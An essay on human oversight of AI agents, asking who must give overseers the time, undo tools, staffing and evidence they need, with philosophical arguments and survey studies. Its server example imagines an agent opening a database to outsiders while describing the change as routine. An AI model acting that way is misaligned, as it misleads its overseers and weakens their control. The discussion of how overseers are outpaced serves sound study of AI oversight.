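# Duties to create the capacity that human oversight of AI requires

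## What overseers are asked to do and what they need in order to do it

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch an AI system while it works and to correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Ethical guidelines and legislation around the world call for it, especially where an AI system could do serious harm. But the person assigned may have no workable way to follow the system, judge it or stop it. One response is to place further duties on those who design or deploy such systems. They would have to slow the system down, give it working stop and undo functions, staff the oversight role, and train and support the person in it.

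In a hypothetical case, a company lets an AI agent maintain its servers. The agent makes 600 changes an hour, and each takes effect immediately. An automatic filter flags 5% of them, or 30 an hour, for one employee whose job is to catch the harmful ones. She takes 90 seconds on average to review a change, and she can undo it only within five minutes of the agent making it.

Thirty reviews take the overseer 45 minutes of each hour, but the flags do not arrive evenly spaced. If four arrive together, she finishes the fourth review after six minutes, a minute too late to undo that change. Another 570 changes an hour go through unreviewed, and her spare 15 minutes would let her check only ten of them. Checking all 600 would take fifteen hours of work for every hour the agent runs.

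The employee is the *overseer*, the person assigned to watch an AI system in operation and to correct or stop it. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many actions itself, such as running commands or sending messages. The firm that designed and supplies the agent is the *provider*, and her employer, which put it to use and gave her the task, is the *deployer*. The European Union's AI Act uses the same two terms.

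The example uses an invented pace to illustrate a real mismatch. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users facing many intermediate actions and outputs, produced faster than they can meaningfully review them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and adds that it compounds with the number of agents. It can also set in long before a failure slips through, so a month without incidents is poor evidence that the overseer is keeping up. Less is known about how people cope with this at work. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

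### Oversight and direct control

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it, to reduce the risks sufficiently. In this role, the overseer does not do the task herself. An administrator who typed in all 600 changes would have direct control, because nothing would happen to the servers until she acted. When she is the overseer, the changes happen whether or not she acts, and she responds to them afterwards.

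Usage of "control" and "oversight" varies. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "control" for operational measures that work before or during a system's operation and aim to prevent failures. It uses "oversight" for measures that belong to policy and governance or come after the event, and that often involve detection and remedy. By these definitions, a programmed rule that bars the agent from the payroll database is control, while the overseer's undo command is a remedy within oversight. Two of the paper's points apply whichever terms are used. Oversight meant to prevent harm always needs some control to act through, and human supervision fails when harm arrives faster than a person can understand and react. The paper's example is fuel injection in a car engine, which runs too fast for anyone to oversee, so engineers set strict limits in advance.

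### Four conditions of effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the most developed account of what an overseer needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and say that an overseer is effective at this if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They use the term "oversight person" because of what "overseer" connotes in the United States.

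An overseer has *causal power* if she can "establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world", which means that something she does has to make a difference to the risk. A mere observer lacks this power, and so does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or objections that everyone ignores by default. A real but unattractive option, like halting an entire production line, still gives her causal power. The server overseer's undo command would be a pseudo-option if it restored a settings file but not the customer records that the agent deleted while the file was wrong, or if it only opened a request in another team's queue. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks might not be effective for AI agents.

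*Epistemic access* means "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation": what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. The knowledge can be incomplete if it is enough for the purpose. Gaube and colleagues describe three steps, and the overseer can fail at any of them. First, the information has to be available to her, but information about the 570 unflagged changes never reaches her screen. Second, she has to notice it, which is hard when the one bad flag looks like the twenty-nine harmless ones. Third, she has to interpret it correctly. She may see that the agent altered an access permission and mistake the change for routine housekeeping when it has opened a database to outsiders.

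The burst of four flags shows that an overseer can have the knowledge and the power she needs, but at different times. During the first five minutes she can undo the fourth change, but she has not read it and does not know whether she should. By the time she knows, after six minutes, she can no longer undo it. This arrangement would pass a checklist that covered only whether she has an undo command and whether she reviews the flags.

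Sterz and colleagues define *self-control* as an overseer's ability to choose any course of action open to her and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep can remove this ability, and so can the job itself. They imagine a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that any normal mind would wander. The server overseer has too much to do for most of the hour, but she may lose self-control too. After two hundred harmless flags in a row, she may approve the next one automatically, before she has read it. Acting fast doesn't in itself rule out self-control, since on this account someone who hits a stop button by reflex to save a factory worker still has it.

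The last condition is *fitting intentions*. The overseer has to want to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to the interests of users and others. Someone with ill intent can use the position to do damage, as a racist overseeing a university's admissions system might. Conflicting roles are a more ordinary problem. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must correct unfair rankings of applicants but must also invite only the best candidates. In the server case, the company would create a conflict if it judged the overseer by how smoothly the agent runs, because every change she reversed would count against her. This condition is harder for other people to supply than the rest. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may not be able to keep people with ill intentions or conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though it suggests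 that a motivating and satisfying job makes good intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together exactly what it takes to be morally responsible for something, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. If that is right, an overseer without a working undo command is badly placed to prevent the harm and, in that respect, not responsible for preventing it. Responsibility must then be judged separately for each risk. An overseer may be responsible for a flagged change that she had ample time to read but not for an unflagged one that went through in the same minute. On this account, several people can also be responsible for the same risk, so the overseer's responsibility does not remove her employer's.

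They deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different amounts. Gaube and colleagues instead assess oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This has the advantage of being measurable, but only by comparison with the same system running without oversight. Otherwise, an overseer who does nothing will score well if the system is very reliable.

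### "Ought implies can"

The four conditions describe what an overseer needs in order to succeed. An older principle, "ought implies can", addresses whether she has a duty to succeed without them. It holds that a person is obliged to do something only if they are able to do it. Philosophers associate the principle with Immanuel Kant, although PhilPapers' *ought implies can* notes that they dispute the attribution and that the principle has had critics in many fields since the 1960s.

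Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, argues that a person who has an obligation at a given time to do something has, at that time, both the ability and the opportunity to do it. First, an obligation to do something entails a reason to do it. Second, a reason for action is always a reason for one of the person's own potential actions, just as a reason for belief is a reason for a potential belief. Third, a person's potential actions are those for which the person has both ability and opportunity. Vranas expects resistance to the second step and spends most of the paper on objections. The best known concerns people who make themselves unable to do their duty.

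The reference to time matters in the server case. If the agent makes a harmful change at 2:00, the overseer may have an obligation to undo it up to 2:05. At 2:06 she can't have that obligation, though she may well have a new one, such as warning the people whose data are at risk.

Much now depends on which of at least three meanings "can" has. The weakest is general ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates it with a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racket. She is able to serve in one sense, but she lacks the specific ability of a player standing at the service line with racket and ball. Employers who point out that their overseer is qualified and fully trained are talking about general ability, which does little to show that the overseer can do the job under actual working conditions. Kittle's *On General and Non-General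 Abilities* adds that an ability may also cover a wider or narrower range of circumstances. An overseer who can catch bad changes only when flags come one at a time has an ability too narrow for the agent, which sends several at once.

Vranas adopts a stronger sense of "can", which requires both the ability to do something and the opportunity to do it on that occasion. Ability consists of skills, physical capacities and knowledge, and opportunity is a situation that lets the person use them. He does not require that success be likely. For example, a chess player can beat an opponent who usually wins, provided that the opponent agrees to play. This standard demands a lot of overseers, because one who would spot only one bad change in twenty still "can" spot the next one.

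Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, hold that a person can do something when she would have a reasonable probability of success if she tried. Because the probability is conditional on trying, laziness is no excuse. A father who will almost certainly stay in bed instead of going to his daughter's hockey game can still go, since he would very probably get there if he tried. Someone without medical training cannot perform brain surgery, even though a fluke is conceivable. This sense of "can" fits oversight best, because people rely on an overseer to prevent harm, and a bare possibility that she might do so is not enough to protect them.

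The probability of success is a matter of degree, and Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, argues against turning it into a fixed threshold. If a psychopath will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck, you have a one in 52 chance of saving him, and you still ought to pick a card. So an overseer who is unlikely to succeed may still have a duty to try, even where it would be wrong to say that she must succeed.

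An overseer's chance of success also depends on how her task is described. Suppose she judges any single flag correctly 99 times in 100 when she tries, and her errors are independent. If she sees 240 flags in an eight-hour shift, her chance of judging them all correctly is about 9%. She can follow the instruction "review each flag with care" but not "let nothing harmful through," and a job description may shift from one to the other without anyone noticing.

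### The duty to oversee and the duty to make oversight possible

The *primary oversight duty* is the overseer's duty to notice and prevent harm by the system. "Ought implies can" limits this duty to what she can do, and she can do nothing about most of the 600 changes. A *capacity-securing duty* is a secondary duty to make someone able to fulfil a primary duty. If the deployer has such a duty here, it might have to slow the agent, hire a second overseer or get the provider to lengthen the undo period. None of these measures is itself oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports a working group's similar view that training, design and organisational conditions are not oversight, but oversight needs them to be effective.

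Political philosophy has a similar idea. Gilabert distinguishes hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, from soft ones that people can change over time, and argues that when a soft constraint prevents us from doing what justice requires, there can be "dynamic duties" to expand our ability to do it. Nearly everything that defeats the server overseer, apart from the limits of her own attention, is soft in this sense, because someone chose the agent's rate, the filter's threshold, the five minutes and the staff of one. But Gilabert writes about agents who expand their own power to act, whereas a capacity-securing duty requires one party to expand another's.

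Lawyers use the phrase "secondary duty" for something else. In tort law, the law of civil wrongs, the primary duty is not to injure others wrongfully, and the secondary duty is to repair the wrong, usually by paying compensation. Vranas describes a similar duty when he says that a debtor who misses the deadline must repay as soon as possible, perhaps with a penalty. Those duties arise after a failure, whereas a capacity-securing duty applies before anything has gone wrong, and a company can breach it for years without any harmful change getting through. The same company may owe both kinds of duty if, for example, it must give its overseer a workable job today and compensate its customers after an outage next month.

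According to Mitchell and colleagues, the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, although developers and deployers should share it, and the mechanisms users would need are virtually absent. When harm follows, people can easily blame the operator nearest to it. If overseers cannot do the job under these conditions, who must make it possible, and would it then be fair to hold overseers responsible for doing it?

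## Why one person's inability can create another person's duty

When the server overseer cannot undo a harmful change in time, "ought implies can" frees her from the duty to undo it. It does not oblige anyone to lengthen the undo period or hire a second overseer. A capacity-securing duty therefore needs an argument of its own, which runs roughly as follows:

1. There is strong moral reason to prevent the agent's harmful changes.
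2. As things stand, the overseer cannot prevent them.
3. Someone else can make her able to prevent them.
4. That party has a special ground for doing so, meaning something about its relation to the harm or to the overseer that is not true of just anyone.
5. So that party has a duty to make her able.

The argument depends most on premise 4. Suppose a courier is walking past the overseer's desk when a harmful change appears on her screen. He has no login and couldn't read the logs if he had one. There is strong reason to prevent the harm, he can't prevent it, and the company could enable him to by giving him an account and a few months of training. The first three premises therefore hold for him as they do for her, yet nobody owes him the training. His inability means only that he has no duty to undo the change. If the company owes the overseer more, there must be another reason, such as that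 it appointed her to catch these changes.

The conclusion is also a little too strong. The company could prevent the harm without her, for instance by barring the agent from the customer database or by switching the agent off. So the duty is either to enable her or to remove the risk in some other way. The duty to enable her becomes pressing when the company keeps the agent running and counts on her to catch its mistakes.

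### Reasons that survive inability

Premise 1 is about a reason, not a duty, because premise 2 would rule out a duty. Philosophers dispute whether the overseer can still have a *reason* to do what she cannot do. The legal philosopher Gardner (2013), in *Reasons and Abilities*, argues that she can. He imagines someone who compulsively washes her hands and cannot stop. She has a reason to seek treatment, and the natural explanation is that she already has a reason to stop washing, which treatment would let her act on. If her inability removed that reason, it would be hard to see what the treatment was for. Similarly, wheelchair users have reason to lobby for accessible buses because they already have reason to travel by bus. They have no reason to *try* to board a bus whose door is too narrow, since trying would be futile.

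At 2:06, then, the overseer has no reason to keep pressing the undo key for a change made at 2:00. She still has a reason to reverse the change, and this gives her a further reason to ask for a longer undo period before the next change. Gardner limits reasons to what is humanly possible. Nobody has a reason to leap over the stars or, by the same standard, to review 600 changes an hour when each review takes 90 seconds.

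Vranas would reject this, because he ties reasons as well as obligations to ability and opportunity. On his view, the overseer's reason to undo the change ends when the undo period ends. The numbered argument does not depend on settling this dispute, because the customers whose records the agent might delete have an interest in keeping them, and that interest gives anyone who can protect the records, including the company, a reason to do so.

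Gardner also postpones discussing duties, and the reasons he describes apply to the person who lacks the ability. He explains why a wheelchair user should lobby the bus company, but not why the bus company should pay for wider doors.

### Four possible grounds

The most obvious ground for such a duty is having caused the inability. The company decided that the agent would make 600 changes an hour and that one person would watch it, and the provider built in the five-minute limit. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, point out that someone who sabotages another person's car may well be indirectly responsible for the accident that follows. The company might reply, correctly, that it did not cause the limits of human attention. But it did cause the mismatch, by giving a person with ordinary attention a task that needs far more. A bigger difficulty is that many people contribute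 to the overseer's inability. A customer whose growing traffic makes the agent work faster is one of them, and no one thinks that the customer must provide a second overseer. Causing her inability seems to create a duty only for those who chose the arrangement and could have foreseen its effect on her.

Profit is a better guide to who should pay for the added capacity than to who must make sure it exists. If the agent saves the company the wages of several administrators, it seems unfair for the company to keep the savings while its customers bear the risk. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks discuss a similar complaint, from a Council of Europe study, that large technology companies get the benefits of AI without the burdens. But a charity that ran the same agent at a loss would owe its overseer a working undo command just as much. And many people who profit, such as a pensioner whose fund holds shares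 in the company, can do nothing about the undo period.

The provider's duty is easier to explain by its role. Designers decide things that nobody else can easily change later, such as whether the agent keeps a copy of a record before deleting it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call such people *enablers*, a group that also includes manufacturers and regulators, and distinguish them from *operators*, who contribute directly to what a system or organisation does. A role identifies the responsible party before anything goes wrong, but roles are partly set by contract. If the role were the only ground for the duty, a provider could end the duty by writing into its terms of sale that oversight is entirely the customer's responsibility. The duty survives such a term because the provider's choices still determine what the overseer can do.

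The remaining ground is being best placed to act. This can be enough in an emergency, as when only one passer-by can reach a drowning child. But it would give too many people a duty to build and staff an oversight system. A gifted engineer at a rival firm might be able to write a better undo function in a weekend, but she doesn't owe it to anyone. Being best placed is still a sensible way to divide the work among parties who already have a duty on some other ground. For example, the company can hire a second overseer and the provider can lengthen the undo period, and neither could easily do the other's part.

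The best argument for such a duty combines causation and role. The company exposes its customers to a risk and relies on the overseer to keep that risk acceptable, and the provider sells an agent that it expects people to oversee. Neither can therefore treat the overseer's inability as merely her own misfortune.

### Meta-task responsibility

An earlier account gives the duty to the overseer herself. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven proposes a "meta-task responsibility", a higher-order responsibility to make sure that one can adequately fulfil one's lower-order responsibilities. A person responsible for undoing harmful changes would also have to make sure that her working conditions allow her to do so without causing harm.

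The proposal addresses a problem with expert systems, which are computer systems that provide information or advice for people's decisions. Users often cannot check the system's output, have little time and cannot get outside help. Van den Hoven calls such users "epistemically enslaved" and argues that they are not morally responsible for disasters that result from the system's errors. Meta-task responsibility limits that excuse because the user was responsible for the conditions under which she had to rely on the system, even though she could not have spotted the error when it appeared.

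Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, disagrees with both halves of this. She thinks the excuse is too generous, because people who cannot check information can often still choose how to respond to it. In one example, French police officers shot and killed a driver after a computer wrongly listed his car as stolen. Even if they had no choice but to believe the computer, they could presumably have done something less drastic than shoot. This bears on premise 2 of the numbered argument. A server overseer who can't tell whether a flagged change is harmful may still be able to undo it as a precaution, and if undoing a harmless change does little harm, her inability is smaller than it seemed.

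Her main objection is that meta-task responsibility puts too much on the user. She divides it into an internal part, which concerns the person's own capacities, and an external part, which concerns everything else the task depends on. A man who has to feed his dog must keep his Saturdays free and know which bus goes to the butcher's. Perhaps he must also make sure that the butcher has chicken livers, though Rooksby already finds this far-fetched and would ask only for reasonable steps. For a member of an organisation, the external part would include checking that the computers work and that colleagues and superiors are doing their jobs. She gives two reasons against assigning all this to each employee:

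- Even the designers of an expert system cannot guarantee that it is free of errors. An ordinary user has even less chance of finding them, and if she hires an expert to look, she cannot judge the expert's work either.
- Information in these systems comes from people as well as machines, and the user cannot tell which. A junior employee could end up responsible for detecting falsehoods that her own superiors had entered.

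Holding such employees automatically accountable would be, in Rooksby's phrase, "asking the impossible". She concludes that the external part falls first on the group as a whole, which should then distribute it with good outcomes and fairness in mind.

This argument is persuasive for the server overseer, who cannot lengthen the undo period or hire a colleague herself. It leaves her with the internal part, such as coming to work rested, and probably with a duty to report that she can't keep up. But Rooksby reasons from a group of equals who decide together how to share a task, and she grants that her position may be less plausible where only some members decide. In most companies only some do, so the natural amendment is to place the duty on them, since they set the agent's pace and the size of the staff. The provider is harder to fit in because it belongs to no group that has agreed to look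 after these servers, so its duty has to rest on what it designed and sold. Van den Hoven does extend meta-task responsibility to IT professionals as well as users.

### Expanding one's own power and someone else's

Gilabert's dynamic duties resemble meta-task responsibility, but he defines the power they involve more exactly. An agent has power over an outcome to the extent that the agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. The agent has *dynamic* power over that power to the extent that the agent can now voluntarily determine whether circumstances change so that the agent becomes more, or less, able to determine whether the outcome occurs.

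A hard constraint cancels a duty that conflicts with it, while a soft constraint only makes success less likely. That may weaken the case for trying, but it does not automatically end the duty. If a finance director refuses to pay for a second overseer, the operations manager faces a soft constraint. He may need a better argument or another budget, but the refusal alone does not end his duty.

Dynamic duties can also count against the best immediate option. Suppose the server company can afford only one improvement this year. Tuning the filter would catch more harmful changes immediately. Rebuilding the agent's logs would catch fewer but allow a much longer undo period next year. Gilabert holds that the second kind of option may be preferable all things considered, if its moral drawbacks along the way are acceptable and it is unlikely to be left unfinished. In the server case, the drawback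 is that customers' records would be less safe for a year, and those customers may not have agreed to wait.

To get a capacity-securing duty from this, we have to add a second party to the definition. B has dynamic power over A's power to the extent that B can change A's circumstances so that A becomes more able to bring about O. When a person expands her own power, her reason to reach the goal is also a reason to acquire the means. But the company's reason to give the overseer the means does not come from the overseer's having a goal, so the argument needs premise 4.

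The company also can't guarantee the result, because the overseer may ignore her training or stay up all night before a shift. *The Food Warden* explains the political philosopher Robert Goodin's distinction between a duty, which prescribes a defined action, and a responsibility, which prescribes a desired outcome. If the company owed only an action, it could meet its obligation by installing an undo command that turned out to be too slow to help. If it owed the full outcome, it would be at fault whenever the overseer chose not to use the means she had. A reasonable middle position is that it owes her conditions in which she would very probably succeed if she tried, which matches Brennan and Southwood's sense of "can".

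Giving someone a new ability can also burden her. An overseer who cannot undo a change has no duty to undo it, because "ought implies can". Once a company adds a rollback command, she loses that excuse, and the company may have grounds to blame her for not using it. Unlike people who expand their own power, she may not have chosen this burden, which is a reason to consult her about the command and about how much time she will have to use it.

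### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks apply the idea of a second-order duty to AI, and their argument starts from risk. By their definition, an agent has a *control gap* if its causal control "falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate". Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Today's machines are usually thought to lack this ability, but designers can build them to act as if they had it, and operators can partly compensate for what is missing.

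They compare two drivers to explain how much control is enough. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes other people to a morally unacceptable risk, even when he gets home safely. A sober and careful driver who has an accident because the sun was in her eyes has no such gap, however terrible the accident. An agent has a control gap exactly when the risk it poses exceeds what is morally acceptable for an agent of its type. Because such gaps endanger others and tend to lead to blameworthy accidents, there is a duty to avoid or close them, which for machines falls on the enablers.

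A gap can be latent, so the enablers may be to blame for it before any accident happens. If an accident does happen, they are indirectly to blame for that too. When a gap in an organisation makes it impossible for operators to do their work properly, the operators have an excuse, because the obstacle was beyond their control. For example, if safety officers and facility managers at an industrial plant fail to put crucial safety measures in place and a machine injures a worker, the operators who oversee daily operations are excused, while the officers and managers are to blame unless they have an excuse of their own.

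The duty can be met without empowering an overseer. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to close a gap. Two increase control, by making the artificial agent a moral agent or by giving its operators meaningful control over it. The other two reduce the control the agent needs, through technical safety barriers or rules about where and how it may operate. The conclusion of the numbered argument therefore has to allow for alternatives.

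Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that, on their reading, the account implies that a machine is acceptable once it makes fewer mistakes than people. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may well be higher. This answers the objection but doesn't specify the standard. If a control gap is the same thing as an unacceptable risk, few people will deny that someone should close it, but they will disagree about which risks are acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also infer too quickly that a gap in an artificial agent must be due to a failure by its enablers. An unforeseeable fault might make the agent too dangerous without anyone having failed, although the enablers would have to act once they knew about it.

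### The means to contest a decision

A more specific duty is to give the overseer information she can use to challenge the system when she doubts it. Suppose each flagged change comes with the agent's own explanation that it is routine. If she sees only that explanation, she has nothing to check it against, and under time pressure she will usually defer to it. *Operator contestability* is the ability of the person using a system to challenge a particular output on specific grounds. Designers can provide it by supplying what philosophers call defeaters, pieces of information that undermine a reason for believing something.

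There are two main kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the system is unreliable in the case at hand, such as a notice that the agent has never worked on this type of database. A rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the output is wrong. If the agent describes a permissions change as routine, a successful test connection to the database from outside would rebut that claim.

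The case for a duty to supply such information is that the company cannot fairly ask for the overseer's judgement while the design gives her nothing to base it on. Much of the duty belongs to the provider, which usually knows best how its agent goes wrong. The overseer's time limits this duty. She already needs 90 seconds for each change, and if the extra evidence takes another minute to read, more changes will pass the five-minute mark before she reaches them. Designers who add defeaters therefore have to make them quick to use or find her more time.

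### Whether the duty shifts

When the overseer turns out to be unable to fulfil her duty, people readily say that it "shifts" to the company. An objector may answer that the duty doesn't shift, because the company has had it since it began using the agent.

The objector is right, and the numbered argument doesn't depend on a shift. But a similar objection to dynamic duties goes further. The political philosopher David Wiens argues that if an outcome can't be achieved now but certain steps would make it achievable, then it was feasible all along by a complicated route. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, replies with the example of same-sex marriage in the United States. Support for it rose from 12.6% in 1988 to 54.9% in 2014, partly because younger generations replaced older ones. Legalising it became highly feasible over that period, and it would be odd to say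 it had been highly feasible in the 1980s. Gilabert regards the choice between the two descriptions as a matter of terminology.

Silva also stresses that feasibility is relative to an agent, so one agent may be able to do what another cannot. A small group of volunteers cannot do much to reform American health care, but members of Congress can vote for a bill. Preventing the changes that the overseer missed was always feasible for the server company but never for her, because every way of doing so depended on other people's decisions. The company's breach therefore began when it started the AI agent under these conditions, not when the first harmful change got through. The company cannot excuse itself by saying that it learned of her difficulty only from the accident, because it could have worked out beforehand that 600 reviews take fifteen hours.

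### The threat of a regress

"Ought implies can" also applies to duties to create a capacity. If the provider has fixed the undo period at five minutes, the company cannot lengthen it and so has no duty to. Perhaps the provider then has a duty to enable the company to lengthen it, but the provider may depend on a supplier of its own. Each duty seems to depend on a further duty, and if inability excuses everyone in the chain, no one has to do anything.

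This worry is harmless when the company already has the money and the staff to help the overseer. If the company must be able to help, it might seem to need a further duty to make itself able, and then another to make itself able to do that, but it already meets all these further requirements without doing anything more.

The version with several parties is more serious, but it usually ends quickly. Even if the company cannot lengthen the undo period, it can slow the agent down or limit what it may act on. If those measures fail, the company can normally stop using the agent. Its duty is either to give the overseer the necessary capacity or to remove the risk some other way, so being unable to do the first does not cancel the duty.

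Sometimes the last option is unavailable too. A hospital may depend so heavily on an automated system that switching it off would endanger patients. Money can also run out, and Wiens argues that such finite resources put hard limits behind the apparently soft ones. Silva replies that some resource limits are hard, but that this does not make the others hard. A company that cannot afford fifty overseers may well be able to afford two, and how much expense it must accept is a separate question. If there really is no way to prevent a particular harm, nobody has a duty to prevent it. People may still have duties to warn others and limit the damage, and those whose own earlier choice left them unable to act may have to answer for that choice.

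### To whom the duty is owed

The company must owe at least part of its capacity-securing duty to the customers whose records are at risk, even though the overseer benefits from it most directly. If the company owed the duty only to her, she could waive it. Suppose she needs the job and signs a statement that she accepts the pace, the five minutes and the lack of a colleague. The customers' records would be no safer, and the customers would have as much cause for complaint as before.

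The duty can't all be owed to the customers either. Suppose the company installs an automatic check that reliably reverses harmful changes. The customers are now safe, but the company's records still list the overseer as personally responsible for every change, and her pay still depends on reviews she has no time to do, so she has a complaint that the customers do not share.

The company therefore has different obligations to the people at risk and to the overseer. It must keep the danger to those people at an acceptable level, which it may do with or without an overseer. It must also give the overseer a task she can do, for as long as it holds her to that task. Switching the agent off would meet both obligations, while taking her name off the records and leaving the agent running unsupervised would meet only its obligation to the overseer.

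## Making oneself unable to intervene

Vranas opens his defence of "ought implies can" with a conversation between a professor and a student who promised a paper by nine in the morning but went to the cinema the night before instead of writing it. At 8:57 the student argues that the duty has lapsed, because "ought implies can" and nobody can write a paper in three minutes. The professor replies that such a principle would let people escape any unwanted duty by making themselves unable to fulfil it. Vranas admits that the professor appears to win the argument.

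A deployer could argue as the student does. Suppose the server company deletes its rollback tool in March to save money, and in June the agent overwrites customer records. By then the company cannot restore them. This is *self-induced incapacity*, an inability to do one's duty caused by one's own earlier choice. Hardly anyone would accept the company's excuse, but philosophers disagree about what is wrong with it.

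### Whether the duty persists or expires

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Michael Stocker defend the *persistence view*, which holds that at 8:57 the student still ought to hand in the paper by nine, so "ought implies can" is false. Their best argument is the professor's, that duties would otherwise be too easy to escape. Stocker, whom Vranas quotes, calls it "at best a bad joke" to suggest he need not repay his debts once he has squandered his money. The view also makes blame simple to explain, because at nine the student inexcusably fails to do what he ought to do. In the Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant's 'ought implies can' principle* (2016), Sinnott-Armstrong grants that many people find this unfair but thinks morality works this way.

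Vranas, Michael Zimmerman and Ishtiyaque Haji defend the *expiry view*, on which the duty ends as soon as the student becomes unable to fulfil it, but the student has already done wrong. Haji, in *Obligation, Responsibility, and History*, imagines that you borrow a valuable book on Monday, promise to return it by Friday and sell it on Wednesday. Until the sale, you have a duty to return the book by Friday. Afterwards you no longer have that duty, but you have wronged the owner and have new duties to apologise, make amends or try to get the book back.

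Both sides have to accept that the duty ends at some point, because at 9:01 nobody has a duty to hand in a paper by nine. They disagree only about when it ends. Vranas argues for the earlier time with this example. You promised to return a friend's rare book by nine today, but you have lost it abroad. At 8:30 you can buy the only other copy, which would please your friend just as well. Clearly you ought to buy it and deliver it by nine. If the original duty were still in force, you would have to deliver both copies by nine, and clearly you don't. A defender of persistence could reply that the second copy replaces the first only because the friend is happy with either, and that nothing replaces the student's paper. Vranas claims only that such examples shift the burden of proof.

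The persistence view draws support from the way people talk. A man who has promised to marry a woman in Boston at nine boards a plane to Seattle at 8:30. When he phones her at 8:57, she may well say, "But you ought to be here by 9!" Vranas answers that she could say much the same at 9:01, when everyone would agree that the duty has ended. If the man asked what he should do now, she would tell him to come back as soon as he can, and it would be strange to tell him to come back by nine. Sinnott-Armstrong can explain the strangeness differently, because he thinks "you ought to" normally suggests "you can" in conversation without entailing it. The advice would then be pointless even though the duty remained.

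The expiry view is strongest on blame. On Vranas's account, the man breaks a duty when he boards the plane at 8:30, because he still has a duty not to do anything that would make him miss the wedding. If the woman calls off the wedding just after he boards, he is still to blame for boarding but not for failing to turn up. The blame for boarding therefore can't come from the blame for failing to turn up, though some defenders of persistence have argued that it does. If she instead waits for him in front of the guests, he is more to blame because boarding had worse consequences.

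This means that the server company was at fault in March, even if the agent never damages a record. The persistence view adds that in June the company fails to do something it ought to do. This makes little practical difference, since both sides agree that the company is to blame and must now make amends.

Two philosophers offer ways to keep part of each view. Southwood, in *"The Thing To Do" Implies "Can"*, imagines burning a first edition of Newton's *Principia* that he has borrowed. He separates the question of what he ought to do from the question of what to do, which people settle by making a decision. After the fire, returning the book cannot be the thing to do, because it makes no sense to decide to return it. He leaves open whether he still ought to. Bradley (2024), in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, distinguishes three uses of "ought". The professor who says "you should hand in your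 paper by 9" might be expressing an ideal, offering guidance or assigning blame. Ability is not required for an ideal, but it is required for guidance and also for blame, unless the person is to blame for being unable. The exception holds because people are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of what they do. So in June, telling the company to restore the records is useless as guidance, but saying "you ought to be restoring them" is fair as an accusation.

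### What ordinary people judge

Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether people without philosophical training accept "ought implies can". Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, ran eight experiments about people who are unable to act through no fault of their own. In the first, 80 participants read about Walter, who has promised to pick up Brown at the airport but cannot because of either a serious car accident or clinical depression. Participants chose among four statements that combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". "Obligated but not able" was chosen by 80% in the accident version and 88% in the depression version. In another experiment, 95% said that a man ought to save a drowning girl even though no human could have swum fast enough.

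In Buckwalter and Turri's last experiment, 85% of participants asked about obligation said that Walter was obligated but unable, while 97% of those asked about blame said that he was unable and not blameworthy. The researchers conclude that common sense rejects "ought implies can" but may accept "blame implies can".

The first conclusion depends heavily on wording. Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that participants were merely summarising the story, in which Walter first takes on an obligation and then becomes unable to meet it. They repeated the accident version with 123 people. With the original wording, 88% chose "obligated but not able". When the options read "obligated, even if not able" and "not obligated, because not able", only 5% chose the first. In a second study, they asked the people who had chosen "obligated but not able" whether they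 meant Walter was still obligated after the accident, and 23 of 31 said no. With clearer questions, 126 of 127 participants judged that Walter was no longer obligated. The majorities were smaller, between 73% and 86%, in stories about a playground worker, a lifeguard and a drowning child.

This reply is convincing for innocent inability, but none of these studies concerned people who, like the student, cause their own inability. *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (Chituc, Henne and colleagues, 2016) did test such cases, and *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) describes the design. Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version his car breaks down on the way. In the other he decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45. Participants read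 both versions and rated, on a scale from −50 to 50, whether at 11:45 it was "still true that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon". When the car had broken down, 68% disagreed, but when Adams had stayed at home on purpose, 60% agreed.

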